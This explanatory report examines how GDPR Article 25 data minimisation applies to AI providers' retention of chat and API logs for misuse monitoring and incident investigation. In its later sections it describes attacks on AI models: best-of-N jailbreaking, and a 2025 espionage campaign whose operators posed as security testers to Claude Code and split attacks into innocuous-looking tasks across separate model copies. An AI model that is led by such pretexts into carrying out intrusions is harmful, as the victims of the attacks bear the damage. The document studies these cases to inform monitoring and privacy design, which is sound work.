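# Data minimisation under GDPR Article 25 and the retention of AI interaction logs for misuse monitoring and incident investigation

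## What AI providers record, and the data protection rules that apply

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the main European law on personal data. It binds companies with an establishment in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, including the large American providers of AI systems. Article 25 requires them to build their systems so that they collect and keep no more personal data than their purposes need. AI providers store interaction logs, which contain prompts (what the user sends), outputs (what the system returns), tool calls (commands through which the model operates other software) and related account data. They do so partly to catch users who commit fraud or write malware, and partly to find out what happened after something has gone wrong. Lawyers, safety staff and engineers disagree about how much of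 this data a provider may keep, in what form and for how long.

### One message to a chatbot

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, uses an imagined message to show how much more people put into a chat than into a search for "symptoms headache nausea". The user tells the chatbot about three weeks of headaches and nausea. The user is also frightened, has said nothing to a wife who is already worried about her mother's diagnosis, and cannot afford a specialist until next month. The provider can store data at each step in handling the message.

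1. The user already has an account. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), that means a name, contact details, login credentials, a date of birth and, for subscribers, payment data and a transaction history.
2. When the user presses send, the phone or browser transmits more than the text: an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), device identifiers, the browser type, the date and the time. OpenAI works out a rough location from the IP address.
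3. The prompt arrives, together with any photo, file or voice recording that the user attached.
4. The app may add to the prompt. A language model remembers nothing from one request to the next, as Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, explains, so the app around it stores pieces of earlier chats, searches them for anything relevant and inserts the matches. A remark about money from last month can end up in this month's question about headaches.
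5. The model may write out hidden reasoning, intermediate text that the user never sees. Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, expects that developers often store this and the inserted memories in some form. Rules that cover only "inputs" and "outputs" could miss both.
6. The model may make tool calls, for example to look for a free afternoon in the user's calendar. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, added details to its consumer policy in July 2026 about what it shares with a connected service and what it receives in return, as Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) records. PPC Land, in *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, quotes a new passage under which outputs can send communications or modify files on the user's behalf.
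7. The output goes back to the user. It may well repeat the symptoms, the wife and the mother.
8. Classifiers, programs that rate text for signs of misuse, attach a score or a flag. Christakis counts these safety signals as interaction data in their own right. The headache message would presumably score low, but a low score is also a record about somebody.

### One request through a business API

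An API lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. Suppose a clinic builds a tool that turns specialists' letters into plain summaries by sending them to an AI provider through an API. The clinic's server sends the letter, so the patient never opens an account with the provider, and the IP address the provider sees belongs to the clinic. The account and network data therefore contain little information about the patient, but the letter itself contains the patient's name and diagnosis.

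OpenAI distinguishes several kinds of stored API data. Its abuse monitoring logs can hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI creates these logs by default for nearly every API feature, though its table shows none for audio transcription, audio translation or the moderation service. Application state is the data a feature must save to work, such as an uploaded file, a conversation the customer wants to continue, or the working files in a container where the model runs code. System data covers account details, billing and usage statistics, but not the customer's content.

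A clinic can ask OpenAI for zero data retention, a contractual setting under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering. If the clinic then uses a feature that requires storage, OpenAI may still store the application state.

By contrast, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not keep API prompts and outputs unless the customer uses one of its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, or a feature that needs storage. Such features include batch jobs, uploaded files and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. What Anthropic keeps from tool calls depends largely on where the tool runs. When Claude operates a computer on the customer's premises, the screenshots stay with the customer, but when it runs code in Anthropic's containers, Anthropic holds the container data for a time. Hidden reasoning also works under zero data retention,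 so providers have no technical need to keep it.

Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with such an agreement, and it may keep conversations that a classifier or a person has flagged as possible misuse. OpenAI retains images that its classifier marks as potential child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a longer retention period for a flagged chat's classification scores than for the chat itself.

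### Three purposes for one log

Providers store all this for at least three reasons, which they tend to lump together under terms like "safety and security". The first is running the service, which means answering questions, showing users their old chats and billing them. The second is misuse monitoring, which means automated or human checks for breaches of the provider's rules or of the law. The third is incident investigation, which means reconstructing what a system and its users did, and why, after harm or a near miss.

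Published policies do not always keep these apart. OpenAI gives one row of its European policy to preventing fraud and misuse and another to legal duties and safety, including investigations of users who break its terms. The types of data in the two rows are identical. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which a newer version has since replaced, drew a somewhat finer line. Anthropic listed payment information for preventing and investigating abuse but not for resolving security issues, and user feedback for security issues but not for abuse. Even there, prompts and outputs appeared under both. (A security issue is also a narrower thing than an incident. A chatbot can do harm without anyone breaking into it.)

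Yet the data that would serve misuse monitoring best are not the data that an incident investigator needs.

Misuse monitoring needs many requests and something that links them, such as an account identifier, but it can often do without the fine detail of any one request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A single version may look unremarkable, and the pattern appears only when a classifier can read many of them together. Anthropic makes the same point about espionage and data extortion campaigns.

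An investigator needs a complete record of the session in which an incident happened. Suppose a chatbot with access to a mailbox forwards the headache message to the user's employer by mistake. To find the cause, the investigator needs the instruction, the text that the app inserted, the reasoning and every tool call with its result, all in order, along with the model version and the permissions that the user had granted. A store of flagged content would probably not contain the session, because nobody broke a rule and little in it would trigger a misuse classifier. A store of classifier scores would show only that nothing looked suspicious. The investigator has no use for the other million sessions from that day, but nobody could have known in advance which one to keep.

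The GDPR requires a provider to explain which data it needs, and giving "safety" as the reason for its logs does not explain this.

### The terms and principles of the GDPR

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The headache message qualifies even if the user never types a name, because the provider can link it to an account. The European Commission's *Application of the GDPR* lists an IP address as an example of personal data. The Commission adds that encrypted or pseudonymised data remain personal data if someone can use them to re-identify a person. A provider might pseudonymise a log, for example, by replacing the account name with a code and keeping the key secure in a separate place.

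The EU is revising the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the present definition of personal data. The Council still had to negotiate the final text.

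The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the user who sends the headache message is in the European Economic Area, they deal with OpenAI Ireland Limited, which names itself as the controller for ChatGPT there. In the other example, the clinic is the controller. Anthropic, for example, describes itself as the processor for data that arrives through its API.

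One company can be both a processor and a controller. The European Commission gives the example of a subcontractor that receives client addresses from a construction company to do building work, and then sends those clients advertising. The subcontractor is a controller for the advertising. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that summarises letters for a clinic is a processor, but it may become a controller when it searches those letters for breaches of its own rules.

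Every act of processing, including mere storage, needs a legal basis. Article 6 offers six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests and rights override them

OpenAI relies on its contract with the user as the legal basis for processing a prompt to answer it. To check the same prompt for misuse, it relies on a legal obligation where it has one and on legitimate interests where it does not. A single logged sentence about a user's headaches can therefore be processed on two legal bases. The sentence is also special category data because it concerns health, and Article 9 forbids processing such data unless a listed exception applies.

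Controllers must comply with the principles in Article 5 whatever their legal basis for processing, and three of these principles bear directly on logs.

Purpose limitation means a controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not further process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A provider that stored the headache message to detect misuse, and later used it to choose advertisements for painkillers, would need consent, a law that permits the new use, or proof that the two purposes are compatible. Compatibility depends partly on the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person.

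Data minimisation means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Counting near-identical jailbreak attempts per account requires the prompts and the account identifier, but not the user's date of birth or address book. Because the data must be adequate, a log can also contain too little. If an AI system emails a user's employer, for example, investigators could not tell why from a log that omits tool calls, even though it would still hold a lot of personal data.

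Under the storage limitation principle, a controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with an exception for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. Suppose a classifier flags a message about a headache because the user mentioned taking too many tablets, and a reviewer finds no misuse. The provider might still want to count the false alarm, but it can do that without keeping the text or the user's name.

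Article 5 also puts the burden of proving compliance on the controller. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires the controller to build the principles into the system from the start.

### The other people in the prompt

The headache message contains health information about at least two people, only one of whom wrote it. The wife and her mother have no account with the provider, did not see its privacy policy, and cannot delete the message themselves.

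This is hard to avoid because people ask for help with matters that involve other people. A user who wants advice on a quarrel describes the other party, and someone who wants a kinder version of an email pastes in the whole thread. When a business uses the system, the person whose data matter most may have no contact with the AI provider, like the clinic's patient.

Newer features can collect data about more people who never typed a prompt. A voice mode can pick up a conversation elsewhere in the room, as Christakis points out, and Google advises users of its spoken chats to ask permission before recording others. A user who connects a phone's address book to ChatGPT sends OpenAI the details of contacts who do not use its services. When a chatbot searches a mailbox, the results can include messages from anyone who ever wrote to the user.

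The GDPR exempts an individual's purely personal or household activity, so a user does not need a legal basis for telling a chatbot about a relative. The exemption does not cover the company that stores the message. When that company relies on legitimate interests, it has to weigh them against the rights of everyone whose data it holds, including people whom users mention. A setting that only the account holder can change does little to protect those people.

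### Three positions

Regulators and privacy advocates broadly hold that a provider should keep little data, because nobody can leak, subpoena or repurpose a log that does not exist. They therefore expect the provider to justify each kind of data it keeps and each extra day of storage.

Incident researchers and safety teams at AI companies generally think that providers should keep readable logs for a limited time. They argue that some attacks and failures become apparent only afterwards, or only across many requests, and that a provider has nothing to examine if it has deleted everything.

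Developers of monitoring systems that hide content from the provider argue that data minimisation and misuse monitoring are compatible. They say a provider can act on a safety signal, a limited alert that gives, for example, the category and severity of a problem, without its staff reading the conversation. OpenAI now offers a version called Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks while the customer controls the storage.

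## The case for keeping little: what Article 25 requires

Those who want AI providers to keep little data rely mainly on Article 25, because it covers a provider's engineering as well as its privacy policy. A provider that sincerely promises to delete old conversations still fails to comply if nobody can remove an individual conversation from its database.

### Building the principles into the system

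Article 25(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) obliges the controller to adopt appropriate technical and organisational measures that put the data protection principles into effect. It gives pseudonymisation as an example of a measure and data minimisation as an example of a principle, then lists the circumstances that the controller must take into account. How much this requires in practice is far from obvious. National regulators, who all sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), have given their interpretation in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the regulators who adopted them also decide whom to fine.

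The EDPB puts most weight on the word "effective". Article 25 prescribes no particular measure, so a provider does not break it merely by lacking a certain kind of encryption. But the measures the controller chooses must produce the intended result, and the controller must be able to demonstrate that they do, for instance with a false positive rate. A provider that stores flagged content should therefore know how many innocent conversations its classifier flags.

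"State of the art" refers to technology that is available on the market, as opposed to something a research group has demonstrated once. Controllers have to keep up with it. A measure that was good enough at launch can stop being good enough, and in the EDPB's view a controller that fails to notice may fall out of compliance. The duty can therefore become stricter without any change in the law. Now that OpenAI sells misuse checks that leave storage in the customer's hands, a regulator could ask other providers why they still need a readable copy. (The answer might be that the checks miss too much.)

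The "cost of implementation" includes staff time as well as money. A controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but it may not use cost as a reason for doing nothing, because the EDPB treats cost as a factor only in deciding how to implement data protection. On this reading, the expense of removing old chats from backups does not justify keeping them forever.

The controller must also consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The EDPB expects a fresh assessment for each activity. These factors count against a general-purpose chatbot, because its logs contain health data and family secrets, it may have hundreds of millions of users, and many of them assume that the conversation is private.

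Finally, the duty starts at "the time of the determination of the means for processing", when the controller is still choosing the architecture, the procedures and the software it will buy. For a chat log, this is when an engineer decides whether to store the account name in the same table as the prompt. The duty then continues for as long as the processing does, with regular reviews. Old systems are not exempt, and the EDPB says that a controller that cannot make one comply cannot use it for personal data.

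### What the defaults must limit

Article 25(2) is stricter. By default, the controller may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. A default is usually the preselected value of a setting, but the EDPB also counts manual procedures, such as granting a new employee access on the first day.

The word "each" matters when a provider uses one log to answer users, monitor for misuse and investigate incidents. The provider has to work out separately which data each purpose requires and for how long. It cannot keep all the data that any of these purposes might require for as long as the longest of them might take.

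The paragraph names four things that defaults must limit, and all four apply to the message about headaches from the previous section:

- **Amount.** This covers the types of data and their level of detail as well as the volume. If a rough location is enough to spot a stolen account, the provider should not record a precise one.
- **Extent of processing.** A provider that needs the message in order to answer it may not do whatever it likes with it. Running a misuse classifier over the message once is one operation. Running it again every month, with new categories, is another and needs its own justification.
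- **Storage period.** Once the purpose no longer needs the data, deletion or anonymisation has to happen by default. The user should not have to find a delete button.
- **Accessibility.** The controller must limit who can see the data and what they can do with it. It may not open the data to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned has intervened. A "share" feature that let search engines index every shared chat by default would fail this test.

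### Who has to comply

Article 25 binds controllers, so OpenAI Ireland must comply with it directly for ChatGPT. The clinic has this duty for the specialists' letters and must also check that its processors handle the data properly. If the AI provider becomes a controller for its own misuse checks on those letters, Article 25 applies to its misuse log too.

A firm that writes and sells logging software without ever handling the data is neither a controller nor a processor. Only Recital 78 covers such producers, and a recital explains the aims of a law without creating duties of its own. Under Recital 78, producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account when they develop products, with due regard to the state of the art, so that controllers and processors can meet their obligations. If a firm sells a logging package with no way to erase one user's records, the firm does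 not itself breach Article 25, but a clinic that installs the package might.

The EDPB tries to close this gap through purchasing. It tells controllers to avoid producers and processors whose systems do not let them comply, and to switch off any functions in the software they buy that have no legal basis. This gives a national health service or a large bank some leverage. A clinic with ten employees can ask an AI company for zero data retention, but it can hardly renegotiate how the company designs its logs.

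### The EDPB's lists, applied to a chat log

The EDPB lists ten elements for data minimisation and eight for storage limitation. It wrote them for every industry and calls them neither exhaustive nor binding. In the tables below, the choices in the right-hand column are examples for a chatbot provider and do not come from the EDPB.

| Data minimisation | A possible choice for a chat log |
|---|---|
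| Data avoidance | Run the misuse classifier while answering, and store no text if the score is low |
| Limitation | Log the prompt, the output and an account code, but no date of birth |
| Access limitation | Let only a small duty team open conversation text |
| Relevance | Record which kind of misuse each field helps to find |
| Necessity | Before storing text, test whether scores alone would catch the same accounts |
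| Aggregation | Keep a daily count of refused requests in place of the requests |
| Pseudonymisation | Replace the account name with a code and hold the key in another system |
| Anonymisation and deletion | When a reviewer clears a flagged chat, delete the text and keep only the tally |
| Data flow | Stop copies from reaching the analytics and test databases |
| State of the art | Check every year whether a newer monitoring tool needs less text |

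| Storage limitation | A possible choice for a chat log |
|---|---|
| Deletion and anonymisation | Build a function that removes one conversation from every store |
| Effectiveness | Try to recover deleted chats and to re-identify users in "anonymous" ones |
| Automation | Give each record an expiry date at the moment of writing |
| Storage criteria | Set separate periods for text, scores and account data |
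| Justification | Write down why 30 days and not seven, with figures on how late misuse comes to light |
| Enforcement of retention policies | Search the database regularly for records past their expiry date |
| Backups and logs | Set an expiry date for backups too |
| Data flow | Look for prompts in "temporary" files such as crash reports |

The item on necessity is the hardest to satisfy. A controller should process a category of personal data only if it cannot achieve the purpose by other means. The EDPB also expects the controller to ask first whether it needs personal data at all, and then whether less data, less detailed data or aggregated data would do. A safety team reverses this order if it starts with the full text of every conversation and asks which parts it could do without.

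Still, the answers depend on the purpose. In one of the EDPB's examples, a public transport company wants to plan its timetables from passengers' journeys. It finds that ticket numbers could identify people who live in thinly populated areas, and it stops storing them because it doesn't need them to plan timetables. An AI provider looking for best-of-N jailbreaks, by contrast, cannot do without the identifier.

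Many organisations fail at much simpler tasks. Findings on data erasure summarised by Forvis Mazars, an accounting and advisory firm, show that retention periods were often unclear or poorly justified and that many organisations had no automated deletion. Some of what they called anonymisation was reversible. Older backup systems caused trouble because their designers had never planned for deleting individual records.

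### Fines and supervision

A breach of Article 25 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of the principles in Article 5, the maximum rises to €20 million or 4%.

In October 2019 the Berlin data protection commissioner fined Deutsche Wohnen, one of Germany's largest landlords, about €14.5 million. The company kept tenants' pay slips, bank statements, and tax and health insurance data in an archive that had no function for deleting data that was no longer needed. Inspectors had criticised the archive in 2017 and found it still in use in March 2019. The commissioner imposed the fine under Article 25(1) and Article 5 for keeping the data, and did not establish that anyone had misused it.

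A Berlin court stopped the case in 2021 because the commissioner had not attributed the breach to a particular person in the company. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that regulators can fine a company without identifying such a person, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Court did not decide whether the archive breached Article 25, and the case went back to the Berlin courts.

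The French regulator, the CNIL, fined the chat service Discord €800,000 in November 2022. Discord had no written retention policy, and its database held 2,474,000 accounts of French users who had not logged in for more than three years and 58,000 that had been unused for more than five. The CNIL treated this as a breach of storage limitation under Article 5(1)(e). During the proceedings, Discord began to delete accounts after two years without use. The CNIL also found a breach of Article 25(2), but for a reason unrelated to retention. When users in a voice channel clicked the X to close the window, the app stayed connected in the background and other people could still hear them.

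Neither company had a working deletion schedule, so these cases offer little guidance on how regulators would treat a provider that deletes after 30 days and can explain why. They do show that regulators will punish storage even when they have found no leak.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (DPC, 2026) describes how companies voluntarily consult the DPC's supervisors before launching a product, and how the supervisors try to have data protection by design and by default built in as early as possible. The DPC (2026) counts about 180 AI products and services on which it engaged with companies between 2021 and 2025. Most of these engagements led to recommendations, and the DPC lists data minimisation among the areas in which it secured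 significant improvements.

Article 25's demands are easiest to see where companies train models on users' data. Meta and LinkedIn had to adopt minimisation measures, give better information and protect under-18s when they used Europeans' data for training, according to *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, illustrate such measures. Developers should define precisely what they want to collect and filter out whole categories before collection, then, where feasible, pseudonymise the data or replace some of it with synthetic data.

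A misuse log is harder to filter in advance than training data, because a name that the filter removes may be the detail that reveals a stalker. But the provider can still work in the same order as with training data, first deciding what the purpose needs and then excluding the rest before it collects anything.

### What people tell a chatbot

The lawyers' argument is stronger because chat logs are revealing. Christakis compared the policies, help pages and settings of five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) as they stood in February 2026. The comparison covers what the companies tell the public, not what happens on their servers.

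Christakis cites a 2024 survey of nearly 4,000 US consumers in which 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. In a British study of chatbot users, 76% lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Together these findings make a good case for strict defaults, because people who do not know what happens to their data are unlikely to look for a privacy setting. In another 2024 survey, 45% of Americans said that chatbot companies should never store health information.

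The defaults Christakis found were not strict. Four of the five services used consumers' chats for training unless the user opted out, and DeepSeek's documents left its default unclear. At OpenAI and xAI, the company behind Grok, one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button could release the whole conversation for training even if the user had opted out. Google users who turned off the setting that lets the company use their chats also lost their saved history, a feature that people want.

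If users left training on, Anthropic could keep their chats for up to five years. If they turned it off, the period was 30 days, and deleting a chat overrode the longer period. Anthropic could evidently run the service and check most conversations for misuse with 30 days of data, so under Article 25(2) it would have to justify the rest of the five years by the needs of training. Google kept conversations for up to 72 hours when saving was turned off, partly to prevent abuse. Nobody outside Google knows how much misuse it misses that way, but the figure makes it harder for others to present a month as the least that any provider could manage.

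Intruders can also steal stored text, and a court can order a provider to preserve it. If a company trains a model on it, the model may memorise parts of it. Christakis reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. This is weak evidence about private chats, because the researchers could start from a published text, whereas an attacker usually has no part of a stranger's conversation to start from. Publicly documented leaks of this kind also appear to be few.

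The evidence on new uses is stronger. In its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on data from people's private messages, obtained through AI agents that users had connected to their email or messaging accounts. The people those users corresponded with would probably have known nothing about it. The DPC told the companies that this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The plans did not involve misuse logs, but they came from companies that were already dealing with a regulator, and they make it difficult to dismiss the fear of reuse as paranoia.

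Supporters of keeping little also argue that people ask different questions when they think someone is watching. The man with the headaches might leave out how many tablets he has been taking, and so get worse advice. Christakis asserts that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves or avoid the uses that would help them most. This is plausible, but Christakis does not measure the effect, and its size is unknown.

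A provider cannot monitor users in secret. Some companies worry that offenders will evade a system for detecting fraud or crime once they learn that it exists. The DPC acknowledges this problem but insists that companies inform people before the processing starts (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Users who read the notice will know about the monitoring, and some will change what they type.

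Christakis proposes Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled option for conversations about health and similar matters. It would strictly limit retention, exclude training and advertising, minimise human review and use cryptography to restrict access by the provider's own staff. It would still allow safety monitoring, which Christakis says he wants to preserve.

### Do the GDPR's own security rules call for logs?

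Safety teams have a good answer to much of this, which is that Article 25 ties the amount of data to a purpose. If the purpose is to catch misuse that takes three weeks to show, three weeks of logs may well be necessary. Article 32 also requires controllers and processors to keep personal data secure, and a company that records nothing will struggle to detect an intruder.

The EDPB supports logging up to a point. Under its security guidance, controllers should keep logs to the extent that information security needs them, and should routinely use audit trails and event monitoring. They should also have procedures for detecting, containing, reporting and learning from data breaches. The EDPB mentions malware detection as a possible measure under Article 25 itself. This guidance is hard to reconcile with reading Article 25 as a ban on logging.

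But Article 32 supports less logging than safety teams might hope. It protects the personal data that a company holds, and the most useful log for that purpose records who opened which file, when and from where. Such a log can show that an employee read a user's conversation about headaches at three in the morning, even though it contains none of the conversation's text. The EDPB also wants companies to pseudonymise their logs, restrict access to them, and arrange the work so that no employee needs to see everything about one person.

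Much misuse has little to do with the security of the provider's data. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to write ransomware endangers the people whose computers the ransomware will lock. A provider may have excellent reasons to look for that user, but it has to justify the search on grounds other than Article 32.

AI agents are the hard case for keeping little, because there is a strong security argument for logging their actions. That argument is much weaker for the text of ordinary chats. If a chatbot forwards the headache message to the user's employer, the disclosure is a data breach under the GDPR. Under Article 33, the controller then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. To describe what happened, the controller must know which message went to whom, which a record of the tool calls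 would show.

Providers do not know in advance which session they will need, but that alone does not justify keeping logs indefinitely. Providers could say the same of every record about every user, for any length of time, so if it were reason enough, the storage limitation principle would have no effect. A provider that deletes logs after 30 days has a stronger case if it can point to attacks that it would have missed by deleting them after seven days.

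## The case for keeping logs: misuse and incidents that show only afterwards

Safety teams do have attacks to point to. Their argument for keeping readable logs has four steps:

1. Some serious misuse is invisible in any single request.
2. To find it, a person or a program has to read many requests together.
3. That is possible only if someone has stored the text.
4. The provider must be able to read the stored text.

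Published cases show fairly convincingly that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. They show much less about how much text a provider has to store, or for how long. Even the companies that do the monitoring disagree about whether the provider must be able to read the stored text.

### Misuse in pieces

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a person asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in another, the same person asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks innocent because security researchers ask such questions all the time, but together they may show that the person is preparing a break-in.

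Attackers can reword a refused request hundreds of times, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, or divide one job into tasks that look routine. They can spread those tasks over several accounts. They can also steal a legitimate customer's API key, the password that customer's software uses to identify itself, so that their requests are mixed with the customer's own.

Stolen keys weaken the case for keeping no logs, because the customer is often the victim. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a company document, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customer's own systems and staff. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations,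 and a hacktivist who used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media.

Much misuse can be found without piecing records together in this way. From January to June 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material after matching files against known images, and 2,018 after a classifier recognised new material. Another 193 reports concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking. Almost 99% of the reports came from methods that can check one file at a time, though those methods may miss things that nobody has counted. The argument for storing everyone's text has to rest on the kinds of misuse that such checks cannot find, and a provider should be able to list them.

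### An espionage campaign in September 2025

The best-documented example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

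The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software then divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave these to separate copies of Claude, which could not see the whole attack. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while the humans chose the targets and approved each move to the next stage.

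Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the attack's extent, banning accounts as they found them and warning the organisations concerned. They used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. Anthropic does not give the number of accounts or the date the campaign began.

The investigators' findings did not all require the same data. Anthropic does not explain which records led to which finding, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

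| What Anthropic found | Data that could show it |
|---|---|
| Requests arrived at several per second, too fast for a person typing | The time of each request |
| Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files | The size of inputs and outputs |
| Routine-looking jobs formed part of an attack | The text of prompts and tool calls |
| About 30 organisations were targets, and a handful of intrusions succeeded | The text of tool calls and their results |
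| Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work | Outputs, compared with the results of tool calls |

A provider that stored no text could still have noticed the speed and the lopsided traffic, but many legitimate programs also send several requests a second. Anthropic needed the text to tell attackers from a busy software company and to know whom to warn.

The case does not support any particular retention period. The ten days came after the alarm, and a provider can freeze the relevant logs as soon as one goes off, so routine retention has to cover only the time before the alarm. Anthropic mentions work that continued across sessions over several days, but does not say how far back its investigators had to read.

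### Status reports in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an investigation that depended even more on text. It involved a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. Anyone who looked at that request alone would have seen no need to investigate further.

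But the user also had ChatGPT edit periodic status reports, which suggested that the authorities had gone ahead without the model and had already run many other operations against critics at home and abroad. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and tactics ranging from forging documents to impersonating US officials. OpenAI then searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of what the reports described.

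Logs record what users type, which may not be true. In the same publication, OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators appeared to deal with hundreds of targets at a time and to take thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI's main evidence was the scammers' own messages, and it could not verify the figures. (Some of the evidence was easier to interpret. In isolated cases, users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".)

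OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a later investigation with less at stake. Two groups of accounts, probably from China, produced comments and cartoons about electricity prices and tariffs. Their prompts and the work reports they gave to ChatGPT revealed a good deal about their methods, including how they hoped to avoid detection by social media platforms. Most of the posts attracted little or no engagement, so this case alone would probably not persuade a regulator to accept the monitoring of everybody's conversations.

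Most of the accounts in these investigations were ordinary ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI stores chats from such accounts anyway so that users can return to them, and misuse monitoring is a second use of the same text. The investigations are therefore weaker evidence for storing text from business customers who have asked the provider to keep nothing.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days. The rule applied at first to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, although Fable 5 has more safeguards.

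Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their chats. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. They could keep zero retention for older models, and on Anthropic's own platform they could turn on retention for only one workspace. But according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, companies could not opt out for the new models, even if they had negotiated zero retention in their contracts.

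Anthropic said that the new models were substantially more capable, that some of their abilities could be used for both harmless and malicious purposes, and that it wanted to look for patterns across requests. In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at real risk, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic probably believes its stated reasons, since companies seldom upset their largest customers without cause, but this does not show that 30 days is the right retention period.

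The rule came with limits on who could see the text:

- By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained conversation.
- A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it.
- A tamper-proof log records every access, and the reviewers cannot alter or suppress it.
- Deletion after 30 days is automatic, unless a safety system has flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.
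- Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported at the launch that Anthropic also promised not to train new models on the data. A technical white paper describes the threats the company has in mind and the privacy controls. According to Forrester, the paper also explains when Anthropic keeps data for longer than 30 days.

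These controls address the part of Article 25(2) that concerns access, but they don't establish that retention is necessary, and Anthropic's own casework complicates the case for it. The company's September 2026 threat report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train a rival model, none of the misuse involved a Mythos-class model. The attackers instead used Anthropic's older and smaller models, for which business customers can still have zero retention.

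Anthropic can reply that Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of that period, that its safeguards may have kept attackers away, and that a stronger model could do more damage if attackers got past them. These points are reasonable, but they mean that the rule is based more on a forecast about new models than on a record of their misuse.

Anthropic also loosened the rule in September 2026 so that customers can keep the log on infrastructure they control. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications, under a temporary arrangement that Anthropic can withdraw. Anthropic cannot easily argue that it needs every customer's logs if it can temporarily do without some of them, though it may well see a known company's internal tools as a smaller risk than an unknown developer's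 app.

### Who has to read the text?

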